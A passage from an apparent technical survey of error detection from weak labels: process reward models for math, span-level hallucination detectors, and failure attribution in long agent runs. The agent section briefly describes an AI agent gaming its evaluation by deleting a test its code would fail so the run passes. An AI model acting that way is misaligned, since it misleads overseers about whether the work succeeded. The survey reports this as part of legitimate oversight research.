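To make this dataset, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *VersaPRM*) had a Llama model mark the first wrong step in a solution and discarded every step after it. The error in a flawed solution is therefore always in the last remaining step. A model that had learned to flag only final steps could find every first error, so the small gap between 46.0 and 49.5 is weak evidence of how well a model locates errors in the middle of a solution.

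The best temperatures fit this explanation. When a ten-step solution ends at its first error, the correct scores are nine 0s and a 1, which pool to only 0.23 at temperature 1. A lower temperature should therefore work better, and the best values were 0.2 on PRM800K and 0.03 on the 14 subjects.

The labels on the 14 subjects are also unreliable. Zeng and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. Both models may therefore have learned some of the Llama model's mistakes, and the test would have counted those mistakes as correct.

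### How much did the stop-gradient help?

The stop-gradient treats the pooling weights as constants during training, which keeps the method from reinforcing its own early mistakes. Jia and colleagues tested it on PRM800K at temperature 0.2, changing nothing else. Average F1 rose from 62.5 to 64.3, with gains on all four sets of problems, ranging from 0.2 points on MATH to 3.1 on OlympiadBench.

The direction agrees with the theory, but the size is uncertain. In a separate experiment with increasing label noise, GSM8K scores fell from 78.1 to 72.8 and then rose to 76.4, which suggests that scores vary by a few points between training runs. The GSM8K set has only 400 solutions.

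### Right answers reached by wrong steps

An outcome label records whether the final answer was right, but a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Two mistakes can cancel out, or the solver can assume something true that needed to be proved. ProcessBench contains equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, so Zheng and colleagues could measure how often solutions with right answers contain wrong steps.

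| Problem set | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | Share of all flawed solutions that reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 3% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 16% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 24% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 34% |

The models that wrote these solutions date from 2024, and stronger models may make fewer such mistakes on the same problems. Jia and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues, on lessons from developing process reward models, for the same observation.

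Solutions with a right final answer but a wrong step break the standard assumption in the more harmful direction, because the wrong step inherits the label "right" and training pushes its score toward zero. The opposite case, a wrong final answer with no wrong step, occurred less than 1% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues removed those solutions.

Jia and colleagues tested how much such noise hurts performance by replacing up to 20% of the clean training solutions in PRM800K with flawed ones still labeled "clean". Average F1 was 64.3 without this noise and 62.4, 62.4, 62.8 and 62.0 at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% noise. Even a little noise lowered F1 by about two points, and more noise lowered it little further.

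This is less reassuring for hard problems, where the real rate is above 20%. Real noise is also more systematic than the noise created by replacing solutions in an experiment. The planted solutions contained the kinds of errors that people had marked as wrong in thousands of other solutions, so the model still had plenty of evidence against them. But an unjustified assumption that rarely changes the final answer would be labeled "right" almost every time, and the model would learn to accept it.

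Such noise can't fully explain the poor result on Omni-MATH. Even a model that missed every error in solutions with right answers could still find the other 66% of errors, but the weakest-link model found only 11.3%.

A chatbot's answer can have the same problem. If a grader checks only whether a biography gives the right year of death, the grader will miss a false claim about the subject's career. Reading every sentence avoids this, but makes the label cost much more.

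### Solutions that correct themselves

The weakest-link rule treats a solution as flawed from its first error onward. Newer reasoning models often backtrack from a mistake and continue from a correct point. The rule still treats such a solution as flawed, even though its final argument is sound and its outcome label is "correct".

Jia and colleagues suggest scoring only what the solution still relies on. After each step, they would build a graph of the current premises and conclusions, delete anything the solution has retracted, and write the rest out as an ordinary derivation. If the predicted probability of an error fell after a step, that step would have repaired something. They have not tested this method. It would also require another model to decide what each step retracts, and that model could make mistakes.

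Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, tested a different solution. For each step, their model estimates two probabilities: aₜ, that the step breaks a sound argument, and bₜ, that it repairs a broken one. The probability gₜ that the argument is sound after step t is

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − aₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)bₜ, with g₀ = 1.

Suppose the probability that the argument is sound, gₜ₋₁, is 0.9, and the next step has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1. The probability that the argument is sound then falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the following step retracts the mistake, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, the probability rises to about 0.91. An outcome label applies only to the last value, while step labels, where they exist, apply to the earlier ones.

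Gan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of solutions with only outcome labels. The table shows average F1 on ProcessBench for several versions.

| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Step labels and outcome labels | 65.8 |
| The same, with repair switched off | 64.5 |
| The same, with outcome labels training only the last step | 61.8 |
| Step labels only | 58.3 |
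| Outcome labels only | 56.2 |
| A simpler model that copies the outcome label to every step | 37.6 |

Outcome labels alone did almost as well as a modest number of step labels, and 19 points better than copying the outcome label to every step. Combining both kinds was better still, which suggests that a few answers with step labels can make many answers without them more useful. The outcome labels were unusually clean, though, because an earlier project had ranked the solutions with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and kept those the model scored most confidently. This removed some solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

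In these results, step labels also helped much more with locating errors than with judging solutions. When Gan and colleagues dropped the step labels, F1 for locating errors fell by 9.6 points, while accuracy at choosing the best of several solutions fell by only 0.2 points.

Switching off repair lowered the score by just 1.3 points, but ProcessBench is a poor test of repair because it scores only whether a method finds the first error. Recognizing that a later step fixed that error earns no credit. None of these scores measure which errors remain in the final argument, which an editor would want to know.

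*GPRM* (2026) checks whether a step is correct in itself, whether later steps use it reasonably, and whether it still helps solve the original problem. Because it looks at later steps, it needs the complete solution, which is a drawback when guiding a model as it writes but not when reviewing a finished answer.

### Do outcome labels beat having no labels?

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a model without step labels or reference answers. They give a language model a solution with a plus sign after each step before a supposed error and a minus sign after the error itself. The probabilities the language model assigns to these signs show how plausible that location is. For an error at step j, the score is

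S(j) = log pⱼ(−) + Σ log pₜ(+), summed over all steps t before j.

The researchers score about 13 solutions together, so that each can serve as an example for the next, and train a new model to choose locations with high scores. This works only because the language model already has some ability to recognize wrong steps. Early versions tended to give every solution the same verdict, so the researchers added a penalty to prevent this.

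The table compares average F1 on ProcessBench. The models differ in size and training data, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Labels for training | Average F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, 7B | Final answers | 40.2 | Jia and colleagues |
| Unsupervised model, 14B | None | 48.4 | Gadetsky and colleagues |
| Break-and-repair model, 4B | Final answers, filtered | 56.2 | Gan and colleagues |
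| Qwen model trained on PRM800K, 7B | Human step labels | 56.5 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Weakest link, 4B | Solution labels from human step labels | 64.3 | Jia and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Step labels on a large scale | 70.5 | Gan and colleagues |
| o1-mini, prompted as a critic | None for this task | 87.9 | Zheng and colleagues |

The unsupervised model, which was twice as large, beat the weakest-link model trained on final answers. On Omni-MATH, it found 34% of first errors, three times as many as the weakest-link model, but accepted only 48% of error-free solutions. Training on final-answer labels therefore does not guarantee better localization than a capable language model can achieve without them.

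Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a process reward model can be useful without locating errors perfectly. When choosing among eight solutions, their model picked a correct answer 60.1% of the time, and the same model trained on human step labels did so 60.0% of the time. This supports their argument for choosing among solutions, but it doesn't help an editor who needs to correct a single answer.

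The strongest result in the table comes from OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored far above every specialized model listed in 2024. The researchers used it as a *critic*, a general language model prompted to find the first error. A critic can reason at length before it replies, whereas most process reward models give a score immediately. There is little reason to learn from outcome labels where a capable critic is available and affordable. There is more reason to do so where there are too many answers for a critic to check, or where no critic is reliable enough on the subject.

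Process reward models and critics both still have trouble with harder material. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) cites results on Hard2Verify, a benchmark with much longer solutions than those in ProcessBench. The strongest process reward models scored between 0.35 and 0.60 on balanced F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on right steps and accuracy on wrong steps. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) also notes that finding wrong steps remains difficult even for strong process reward models and critics.

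*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows that critics can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. When judging whether model-written proofs were valid, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, correctly rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. The figure fell to 55.1% when its explanation and the location of the error also had to match the experts', as judged by another model. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore gave the wrong location or the wrong reason.

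## Comparison with detectors trained on marked spans

Marked spans show a learner which claims inside a false answer are true, which response-level labels cannot do. An annotator who marks only the viaduct claim in the Kolbe biography as false also labels the retirement date that follows it as true. Such labels can help correct late blame, where a detector flags true words after a false claim, an error that clean answers cannot correct.

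Whether this is worth paying for depends on the price of the marks and on how many of them are wrong.

### Where the marks come from

People can mark spans as they read. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can locate errors in image captions averaging more than 200 words. They paid an annotation company 12 yuan for each accurate caption and 17 yuan for each one with errors, which its staff had to correct. Locating and correcting the errors therefore added about 40% to the price. A grader who only had to give a verdict could stop at the first error, but would still have to read every error-free answer to the end.

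When a person reads the whole answer anyway, recording a single verdict instead of marking the false spans saves fairly little work. Response-level labels take far less work to collect only when they come from software tests, reference answers or user complaints.

A critic model can mark spans for much less, as the estimate by Rykov and colleagues of under a cent per answer shows.

Claim-by-claim checking is more thorough. Systems such as SAFE and FActScore split an answer into claims, retrieve evidence for each and judge the claim against it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and language model calls. These systems also reword the claims, so their judgments are no longer tied to the exact words in the answer.

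*Enoki* describes a method that keeps this link, although it checks claims against a supplied reference text instead of search results. It extracts a series of facts, each adding one detail to the one before. Suppose an answer states that a mushroom is "cultivated in northern China" and the reference mentions only China. The method first checks "cultivated in China", which passes, and then "cultivated in northern China", which fails, so it marks only "northern".

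The method also labeled EnokiQA, a set of answers that average about 5,700 characters. Two people independently marked 100 of these answers and agreed on about 80% of characters, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was only 0.58. Compared with the final human marks, the automatic labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.867 for sentences but 0.569 for spans. The method was much better at identifying the false sentence than the exact false words, though an editor may only need the sentence.

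### Scoring a location

The simplest measure, the share of tokens a detector labels correctly, is misleading because few tokens are false. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, trained classifiers on a language model's hidden states and tested whether they could locate fake facts planted in ReFact, a set of fairly long texts. The classifiers labeled 95% to 96% of tokens correctly, but their best F1 for false tokens was 0.35.

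About 4% of the tokens were false, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been about 96% accurate. Suppose 40 of a text's 1,000 tokens are false, and a detector flags 40 tokens, 14 of them correctly. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.35. It makes 52 mistakes, so its accuracy is 94.8%, lower than if it had flagged nothing.

Token-level or character-level F1 avoids this problem but depends on where the annotator starts and ends each mark. Marked spans are often longer than the error. Obeso and colleagues point this out about the machine-made marks in their training data, and Preiß notes that some ReFact marks cover whole rewritten sentences, including harmless introductory phrases.

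Suppose an annotator marks "born in 2002" in the sentence "She was born in 2002", and only the year is wrong. A detector that flags just "2002" finds four of the 12 marked characters, for an F1 of 0.50. Flagging the whole sentence scores 0.75, even though it locates the error less precisely.

*Enoki* instead uses Span Coverage F1, which gives credit for predicted spans that lie inside a marked span and for marked spans that contain at least one prediction. The detector that flags "2002" would now score 1, while the one that flags the whole sentence would score 0 if a prediction has to lie entirely inside the mark. The measure is also too generous, because flagging one harmless word inside a long marked passage would get full credit.

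Detector scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same measure, because the choice of measure can change a score a great deal. LettuceDetect, for example, is a small detector trained on RAGTruth's human marks. On RAGTruth's question-answering part, *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a character F1 of 64.4% for the larger version of LettuceDetect, while *Enoki* reports a Span Coverage F1 of 38.0% for the same version.

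More precise marks would also help. Wang and colleagues had annotators correct each caption while keeping its structure and vocabulary, then automatically compared the two versions and marked only the words that had changed.

### Training on the marks of several critics

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector called TokenHD without any human marks in its training data. They proceeded as follows:

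1. GPT-4o-mini writes two solutions to each of many mathematical problems.
2. Four critics each list the false fragments in every solution, and repeat this to reduce random variation.
3. OpenAI's o4-mini, which is also one of the four critics, repairs fragments that the critics misquoted. At first only 64% matched the solution word for word, and after up to three rounds of repair 98% did.
4. Each token gets a score from each critic, equal to the share of that critic's attempts that marked it. A weighted average combines the four scores.
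5. The researchers discard solutions that have a wrong final answer but no marked error, along with those whose marks are too inconsistent. They train a small language model to predict the token scores in the remaining 49,000 or so.

Because false tokens are rare, the training loss gives them extra weight. If 4% of a solution's tokens were false, each would count 24 times as much as a true one.

The weights in step 4 are learned from a small set of solutions with more trusted marks from GPT-5 and o3. Against the trusted marks, the combined marks had a token F1 of 60.2% with equal weights and 78.2% with learned weights. If only the strongest critic, o4-mini, marks an error, equal weights give the false tokens a score of 0.25, below the cut-off of 0.5, while a weight of 0.7 for o4-mini would keep them above it. Dropping the two weakest critics barely changed the F1, at 78.8%, so much of the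 gain probably came from giving the better critics more weight. However, a detector trained on o4-mini's marks alone did worse than one trained on the weighted combination.

The table shows results on two sets of problems. The score is token F1 for flawed solutions and the share of tokens left unflagged for clean ones. All values are percentages.

| Model | MATH-500: flawed | Clean | AIME 2025: flawed | Clean |
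|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (critic) | 55.1 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4.1 (critic) | 46.6 | 98.6 | 56.2 | 100.0 |
| o4-mini (critic) | 71.4 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 9.9 | 98.9 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| TokenHD, 0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8 | 64.3 | 89.3 |
| TokenHD, 8B | 64.6 | 98.7 | 68.9 | 95.8 |

Both detectors located errors better than three of the four critics that supplied their training marks (including one not shown), without writing out any reasoning. Averaging can cancel mistakes that critics make independently, but not mistakes they share.

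A high score on clean solutions can still mean several false flags per solution. If TokenHD leaves 98.7% of tokens unflagged, a clean 500-token solution gets about six false flags on average. The 98.7% figure does not show how many clean solutions have no false flags.

Min and colleagues also report that TokenHD beat a 72-billion-parameter process reward model by 30 to 57 points. They gave every token the score of its step, which puts the process reward model at a disadvantage. If a 30-token step contains five false tokens, a model that flagged exactly that step would have a precision of one sixth and a token F1 of 29%. The comparison shows that TokenHD is more exact within steps, but not that it is better at finding which steps contain errors.

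TokenHD worked on science and finance questions without further training, but its token F1 fell to 49.4% and 41.3% on two sets of programming problems. Adding programming examples to the training data raised these scores to 73.6% and 70.2%. On mathematical solutions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, it scored 41.4%, and extra training examples, including some from that model, raised this only to 42.5%. A detector's accuracy can therefore depend heavily on the subject and on the model whose errors it learned from.

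The test marks also came from GPT-5 and o3. Human raters rated the mathematics and science marks 4.63 out of 5 on average, though another language model helped them judge. None of the tests used long factual prose.

### Entities checked on the web

Obeso and colleagues created the LongFact++ questions that Fujikawa and Sato later used, and had several language models write long factual answers to them. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out names, dates, citations and other entities in each answer, searched the web, and labeled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers treated entities with either of the last two labels as false.

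Their simplest detector is a linear probe, which computes a score pᵢ = σ(wᵀhᵢ + b) from the hidden state hᵢ at each token, where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With CE for cross-entropy, the training loss is

L = (1 − ω) Σ cᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ).

The first sum runs over all tokens. Each token takes the label of its span, or "true" if the token lies outside every checked span. The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside checked spans and 1 elsewhere. The second sum runs over the checked spans, and the maximum is over the tokens in span s. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the loss shifts from the first sum to the second.

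The second sum is max pooling with the span as the bag. If the mark covers "born in 2002", one high-scoring token is enough, so the probe does not have to treat "born" as false. For a supported entity, every token must score low. This is still multiple-instance learning, but the marks already provide most of the localization, since the median bag has five tokens and a LongFact++ answer has about 740.

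The table shows AUROC for entities in answers by two Llama models. HealthBench consists of medical questions not used in training. Semantic entropy, an older method, samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings vary. LoRA adds a small number of trainable parameters to the language model itself.

| Detector | LongFact: 8B | 70B | HealthBench: 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.604 |
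| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.856 | 0.873 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.906 |

The LoRA probes detected 68% to 72% of false entities at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones. In an answer with 40 checked entities, four of them false, a probe with a 70% detection rate would flag an average of 2.8 false entities and 3.6 supported ones. An editor would check about six entities instead of 40 but would miss about one error per answer on average. Obeso and colleagues consider this performance insufficient for high-stakes use.

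The labels are also imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a larger check, the researchers planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia passages. The labeling process caught 80.6% of the errors but also labeled 15.8% of the unchanged entities it checked as false. At those rates, in an answer with four false entities out of 40, the process would label about three entities false correctly and six incorrectly. If half the entities were false, only about a sixth of those it labeled false would be labeled incorrectly.

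Some of the wrong marks are probably systematic. Claude's instructions were to be skeptical of obscure claims and to choose "insufficient information" when it could not verify one. Obscure facts can therefore end up labeled false. The probe may then learn to treat obscurity as a sign of falsehood, a bias that response-level labels can also teach.

The test labels came from the same process, so a probe that had learned this bias could score well because of it. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 test answers, AUROC rose by about 0.01. This suggests the result does not depend on the quirks of one critic, but two Claude models may well make some of the same mistakes.

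Entity marks also fit some errors poorly. The claim that someone was elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946 can be false even though the academy and the year are both real. In such cases Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase.

Other researchers have trained detectors on hidden states. Han, Band and colleagues report that a small probe can match methods that need many sampled answers (*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*). Chandler, Abburi and colleagues trained a token classifier for a competition on marking false spans in 14 languages and came first for French (*Deloitte (Drocks) at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025).

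### Reinforcement learning on human marks

Dong and colleagues used RAGTruth's human-marked spans to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons in words before it lists the false spans. The model learned first from selected examples written by a stronger model, and then through reinforcement learning. Its reward was the character-level F1 between its spans and the human-marked spans, or 1 if there were no spans in either set.

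This reward is unstable for short spans, because a shift of one token can cut it from 1.0 to 0.2. When the reward was below 0.6, a larger teacher model often commented on the reasoning and asked a guiding question without revealing the answer. The student then tried again. The researchers accepted any attempt above 0.6, partly so that the student would not learn the annotators' mistakes.

The table shows results on RAGTruth, where the task is to find statements that the supplied documents do not support. Values are F1 percentages.

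| Method | Spans | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, large version | 58.9 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 4B, selected examples only | 58.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen 4B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 60.2 | 84.0 |
| Qwen 4B, with teacher's questions | 63.3 | 84.8 |

The full method improved the span score by 4.6 points over training on examples alone, but the whole-answer score by only 0.1. Measuring only whole answers would therefore have missed most of the benefit of the extra training.

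GPT-5, prompted without special training, had a span F1 of 42.9%. It found 71% of the marked characters, but only 31% of the characters it flagged were marked. Some of the other flagged text may be real errors that the annotators missed, or correct words next to an error, but the score alone doesn't distinguish these from false alarms.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains one detector on response-level labels and another on span labels from the same long factual answers. LongFact++ comes close to allowing this comparison. Fujikawa and Sato's best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.784 and 0.752 on answers by two Llama models, and the LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.904 and 0.927 on answers by Llama models of the same sizes. These figures do not show which labels work better, because Fujikawa and Sato measured how well a detector ranks whole answers, while Obeso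 and colleagues measured how well it ranks entities. A fair test would train both detectors on the same answers and score both on entities.

One experiment by Obeso and colleagues tests an easier alternative to marking spans in long answers. Short factual questions come with reference answers, and a short answer usually makes only one claim, so its response-level label also serves as a span label. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short answers.

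Yang and colleagues' study of news articles allows another partial comparison. The best model trained on marked sentences located false sentences better than one trained on article labels for the same articles, but the article-label model did better once it had about seven times as many labels. The models differed in more than their labels, so this is weak evidence that a large supply of coarse labels can make up for their lack of detail.

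Getting seven times as many labels is realistic if they are a by-product of something else, but less so if people must read every text. At the caption prices above, the money needed to mark 100 texts would buy only about 140 verdicts on accurate texts.

Claim-by-claim checking can also compete with detectors trained on marked spans. On *HalluEntity*, a benchmark of long texts with individual entities marked, the strongest version of *Enoki* had an AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.720 for the best such detector. That version of *Enoki* used a 120-billion-parameter model to extract facts, so checking claims separately may not account for the whole difference.

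### Have critics made response-level labels unnecessary?

The case for critics is strong where they can judge the material. They can mark thousands of long answers, and a detector may not need many more than that. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes for three more language models on only 2,000 marked answers each, and the probes reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact. TokenHD's gains from additional training data had slowed considerably by the halfway point. If a few thousand machine-marked answers are enough, there is little reason to use tens of thousands of response-level labels instead.

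However, a critic needs knowledge of the subject or a way to look things up. When Obeso and colleagues asked the Llama models whether sentences in their own long answers were false, AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68. Stronger critics have appeared since, but they cannot use a web search to settle a claim about a company's private records or an unpublished experiment.

Response-level labels are most useful when they carry information that critics lack. A software test can show whether a program works even if no critic can find the bug, and a customer knows whether the advice solved the problem. These labels can also be wrong, but their errors are unlikely to be the same as a critic's.

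### Combining the two kinds of label

Developers can use both kinds of label. They could train on many answers with response-level labels and add a second loss for the few that have marks:

L = Σ CE(y(B), ŷ) + λ Σ CE(y(xᵢ), pᵢ).

The first sum covers all answers, and the second covers only the claims in marked answers. λ sets how much the marks count. In mathematics, Gan and colleagues found that a mixture of outcome and step labels located errors better than either kind alone. These studies have not tested whether this holds for long factual prose.

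A smaller set of marks could be enough to choose the pooling rule, temperature and cut-off, as Jia and colleagues did for mathematical solutions. Min and colleagues used a small trusted set to decide how much to rely on each critic, which improved their training marks by 18 points.

Response-level labels can also help check critics. If a careful grader has found an answer entirely true, every error that a critic marks in it is a false alarm. At the 15.8% rate that Obeso and colleagues measured, a clean answer with 14 entities would get at least one wrong mark about 91% of the time if the mistakes were independent, so a few dozen clean answers would reveal the problem without anyone marking spans. If the critic finds nothing in an answer known to be false, it has missed an error, which is why Min and colleagues discarded such solutions. But if the critic marks the wrong claim in a false answer,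 the response-level label cannot reveal the mistake.

Catching that mistake requires some human marks, but a few hundred can be enough. If a detector finds 70% of 300 marked errors, the margin of error is about five percentage points, or somewhat more if errors cluster in the same answers. That is precise enough to distinguish a good detector from a poor one, but not to choose between two that are nearly equal. The marks used for this test should be separate from those used for tuning.

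Test sets should also cover errors that a language model made itself. Wang and colleagues planted errors in corrected captions and removed those that a model could spot without seeing the image. Even so, the best token F1 they report was 0.66 on planted errors and only 0.13 on real ones. A detector tested only on planted errors could seem far more useful to an editor than it is.

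## Overseeing long agent runs with outcome labels

An AI agent working on a task can take hundreds of steps, such as reading files, searching the web, editing code and messaging other agents. The whole run often gets only one label, a pass or fail from a test of the final result. In multiple-instance learning terms, the run is a bag, each step is an instance, and a failed run is a positive bag. Researchers call the search for the step that caused the failure *failure attribution*.

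### What strains the standard assumption

The standard assumption implies that every failed run contains a wrong step and that no passed run does. Agent runs violate both parts of this assumption more often than written answers do. An agent can undo a mistake and still pass, and a system outside its control can make a run fail even when every step was right.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program, and automatic tests decide whether it succeeded. The agent deletes the wrong file at step 40, then notices and restores it at step 43. If the run passes, training treats the deletion as harmless and lowers the error score of similar deletions in other runs.

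Other failures come from the environment. If a server is down, the run can fail even though every step was sensible, and training then raises the score of some sensible step. Telling these cases from real mistakes takes work. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that their annotators had to visit the websites an agent had used and check whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it.

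Some steps cause a failure only in combination. One agent might change a function to return meters while another writes code that expects feet. Each edit is fine by itself, and changing either one would fix the program, so either edit counts as the responsible step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and flawed system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models.

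A run can also pass because the agent cheated, for example by deleting a test that its code would have failed. The learner then treats deleting tests as harmless, much as a right final answer in mathematics can hide a wrong step. Such cases may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a method that examines only failed runs will miss any cheating in runs that pass.

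### Marking the responsible step

Zhang and colleagues define a *decisive error* by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The responsible step is

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

Adjusting the later steps causes a problem. If they all become correct, then correcting almost any mistake, even one the agent had already repaired, produces a success. Read literally, the definition therefore picks the first mistake in the run, whether or not it mattered. In practice, the annotators looked for the most serious mistake, and Zhang and colleagues admit that judging severity can be subjective.

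The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs on real-world questions. Automatically assembled teams of agents produced 126 of them, each at most ten steps long. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a human-designed team, and average 52 steps, with the longest reaching 130. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the runs, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

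TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, marks every error instead of only the decisive one. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), it has 841 marked errors in 148 runs, an average of nearly six per run. A reviewer who stopped at the first error in such a run would miss most of them.

Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark described in *ReCast* (2026), avoids the need to work out causes afterwards. Its makers planted one error in each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed, which shows that the planted step was enough to cause the failure. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, though, as they were in the tests on image captions. *DeFA* (2026) also notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer for the responsible step.

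### Prompted judges and learned detectors

The first methods for failure attribution asked a language model which agent and which step caused the failure. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4o a whole long run without the correct answer to the task, it named the right agent 53% of the time but the right step only 3.5% of the time, less than the 4.2% expected from random guessing. Asking about one step at a time raised step accuracy to 8.8%. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, every method they tried found almost none of the decisive errors.

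*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, SOAP, with other newer methods. The table shows how often each method named exactly the right step on Who&When without being given the correct answer. The prompted methods used GPT-5, and the last three used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | Training or reference data | Short runs | Long runs |
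|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Judge sees the whole run | None (prompted) | 18.5% | 4.6% |
| Judge repeatedly picks a half | None (prompted) | 41.8% | 21.8% |
| CHIEF, which builds a graph of causes | None (prompted) | 27.5% | 25.3% |
| ErrorProbe, which checks its own diagnosis | None (prompted) | 49.2% | 16.1% |
| StepFinder | Corrupted runs with step labels | 15.9% | 13.3% |
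| OAT | Successful runs | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| SOAP | Failed runs | 47.6% | 34.5% |

SOAP had the best score on long runs, but that test set has only 29 runs, so each one is worth 3.4 points. It beat the best prompted method by about three runs. *FALAT* (2026), which traces dependencies between steps, reports 46.0% on short runs and 29.1% on long ones in its own tests.

The evidence on whether better models make better judges is mixed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent improvement with model size when it prompted models directly. But in tests by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, the judge that repeatedly picks a half scored 41.8% on short runs with GPT-5, up from 22.2% with GPT-4o, and 21.8% on long runs, up from 4.6%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the prompted scores probably understate what the best current models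 can do.

Other researchers train on step labels. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one such method, AgenTracer, which learned from 2,500 failures with annotated steps. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) introduced OAT, which needs no step labels. It learned from fewer than 100 successful runs to flag departures from how such runs usually go. Those runs came from a different collection than Who&When, which partly explains OAT's low scores here.

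### Learning from failures alone

SOAP raises a puzzle, because it learns only from runs that failed. Every label is then positive, and Sabato and Tishby's example shows that such labels alone cannot separate wrong steps from right ones. SOAP gets around this by assuming that most steps in a failed run are ordinary, and then looking for the unusual ones:

1. An open language model reads each run, and the method averages its hidden states over each step to get a vector vₜ.
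2. A singular value decomposition of all these vectors finds the main directions in which steps vary. The researchers select a band C of these directions.
3. Each step gets the score S(t) = 1/(q(t) + ε), where q(t) is the average squared projection of vₜ onto the band and ε is a tiny constant. A step that fits the common patterns poorly has a small q and therefore a high score.

These scores suffer from late blame. After a wrong click, for example, an agent may spend many steps on failed attempts to recover, and these look stranger than the click itself. SOAP corrects for this with the model's attention, which shows how much each later step t draws on an earlier step i. With wᵢₜ for that weight, the final score is

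S̃(i) = S(i) + γ · Σ wᵢₜS(t) / Σ wᵢₜ, summed over all later steps t.

Suppose a wrong click scores 2 and a later failed retry scores 3. If the steps that depend on the click average 3, those that depend on the retry average 1, and γ is 0.6, the final scores are 3.8 for the click and 3.6 for the retry, so the click now ranks first.

On the short runs, this correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. On the long runs, where late blame should matter more, it added only 1.2 points, and with a different language model it added nothing.

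The outcome labels contribute little to these results. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues replaced the failed runs with runs from an unrelated collection. On short runs, failed runs from that collection gave 42.9% and successful ones gave 38.1%, while on long runs both gave 28.7%. Knowing that a run failed therefore added about five points on short runs and nothing on long ones. Random directions, which contain no information from any run, still gave 33.3% on short runs and 25.3% on long ones.

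Even random directions did better than chance, partly because the researchers chose SOAP's settings using step labels from a fifth of the runs, about 25 short and 12 long ones. A classifier trained directly on the same labels reached 43.9% on short runs but only 20.7% on long ones. A few step-labeled runs were therefore more useful for tuning SOAP than for training a detector from scratch, but SOAP still needed some step labels.

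### Comparing failed and passed runs

Programmers have long used a simpler method to find bugs from outcome labels. *Spectrum-based fault localization* runs many tests and ranks each part of a program by how often it was active in failed tests and in passed ones. For a given part, let a be the number of failed tests that used it and b the number of passed tests that did. With F failed and P passed tests in total, three common formulas are

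Ochiai = a / √(F(a + b)),

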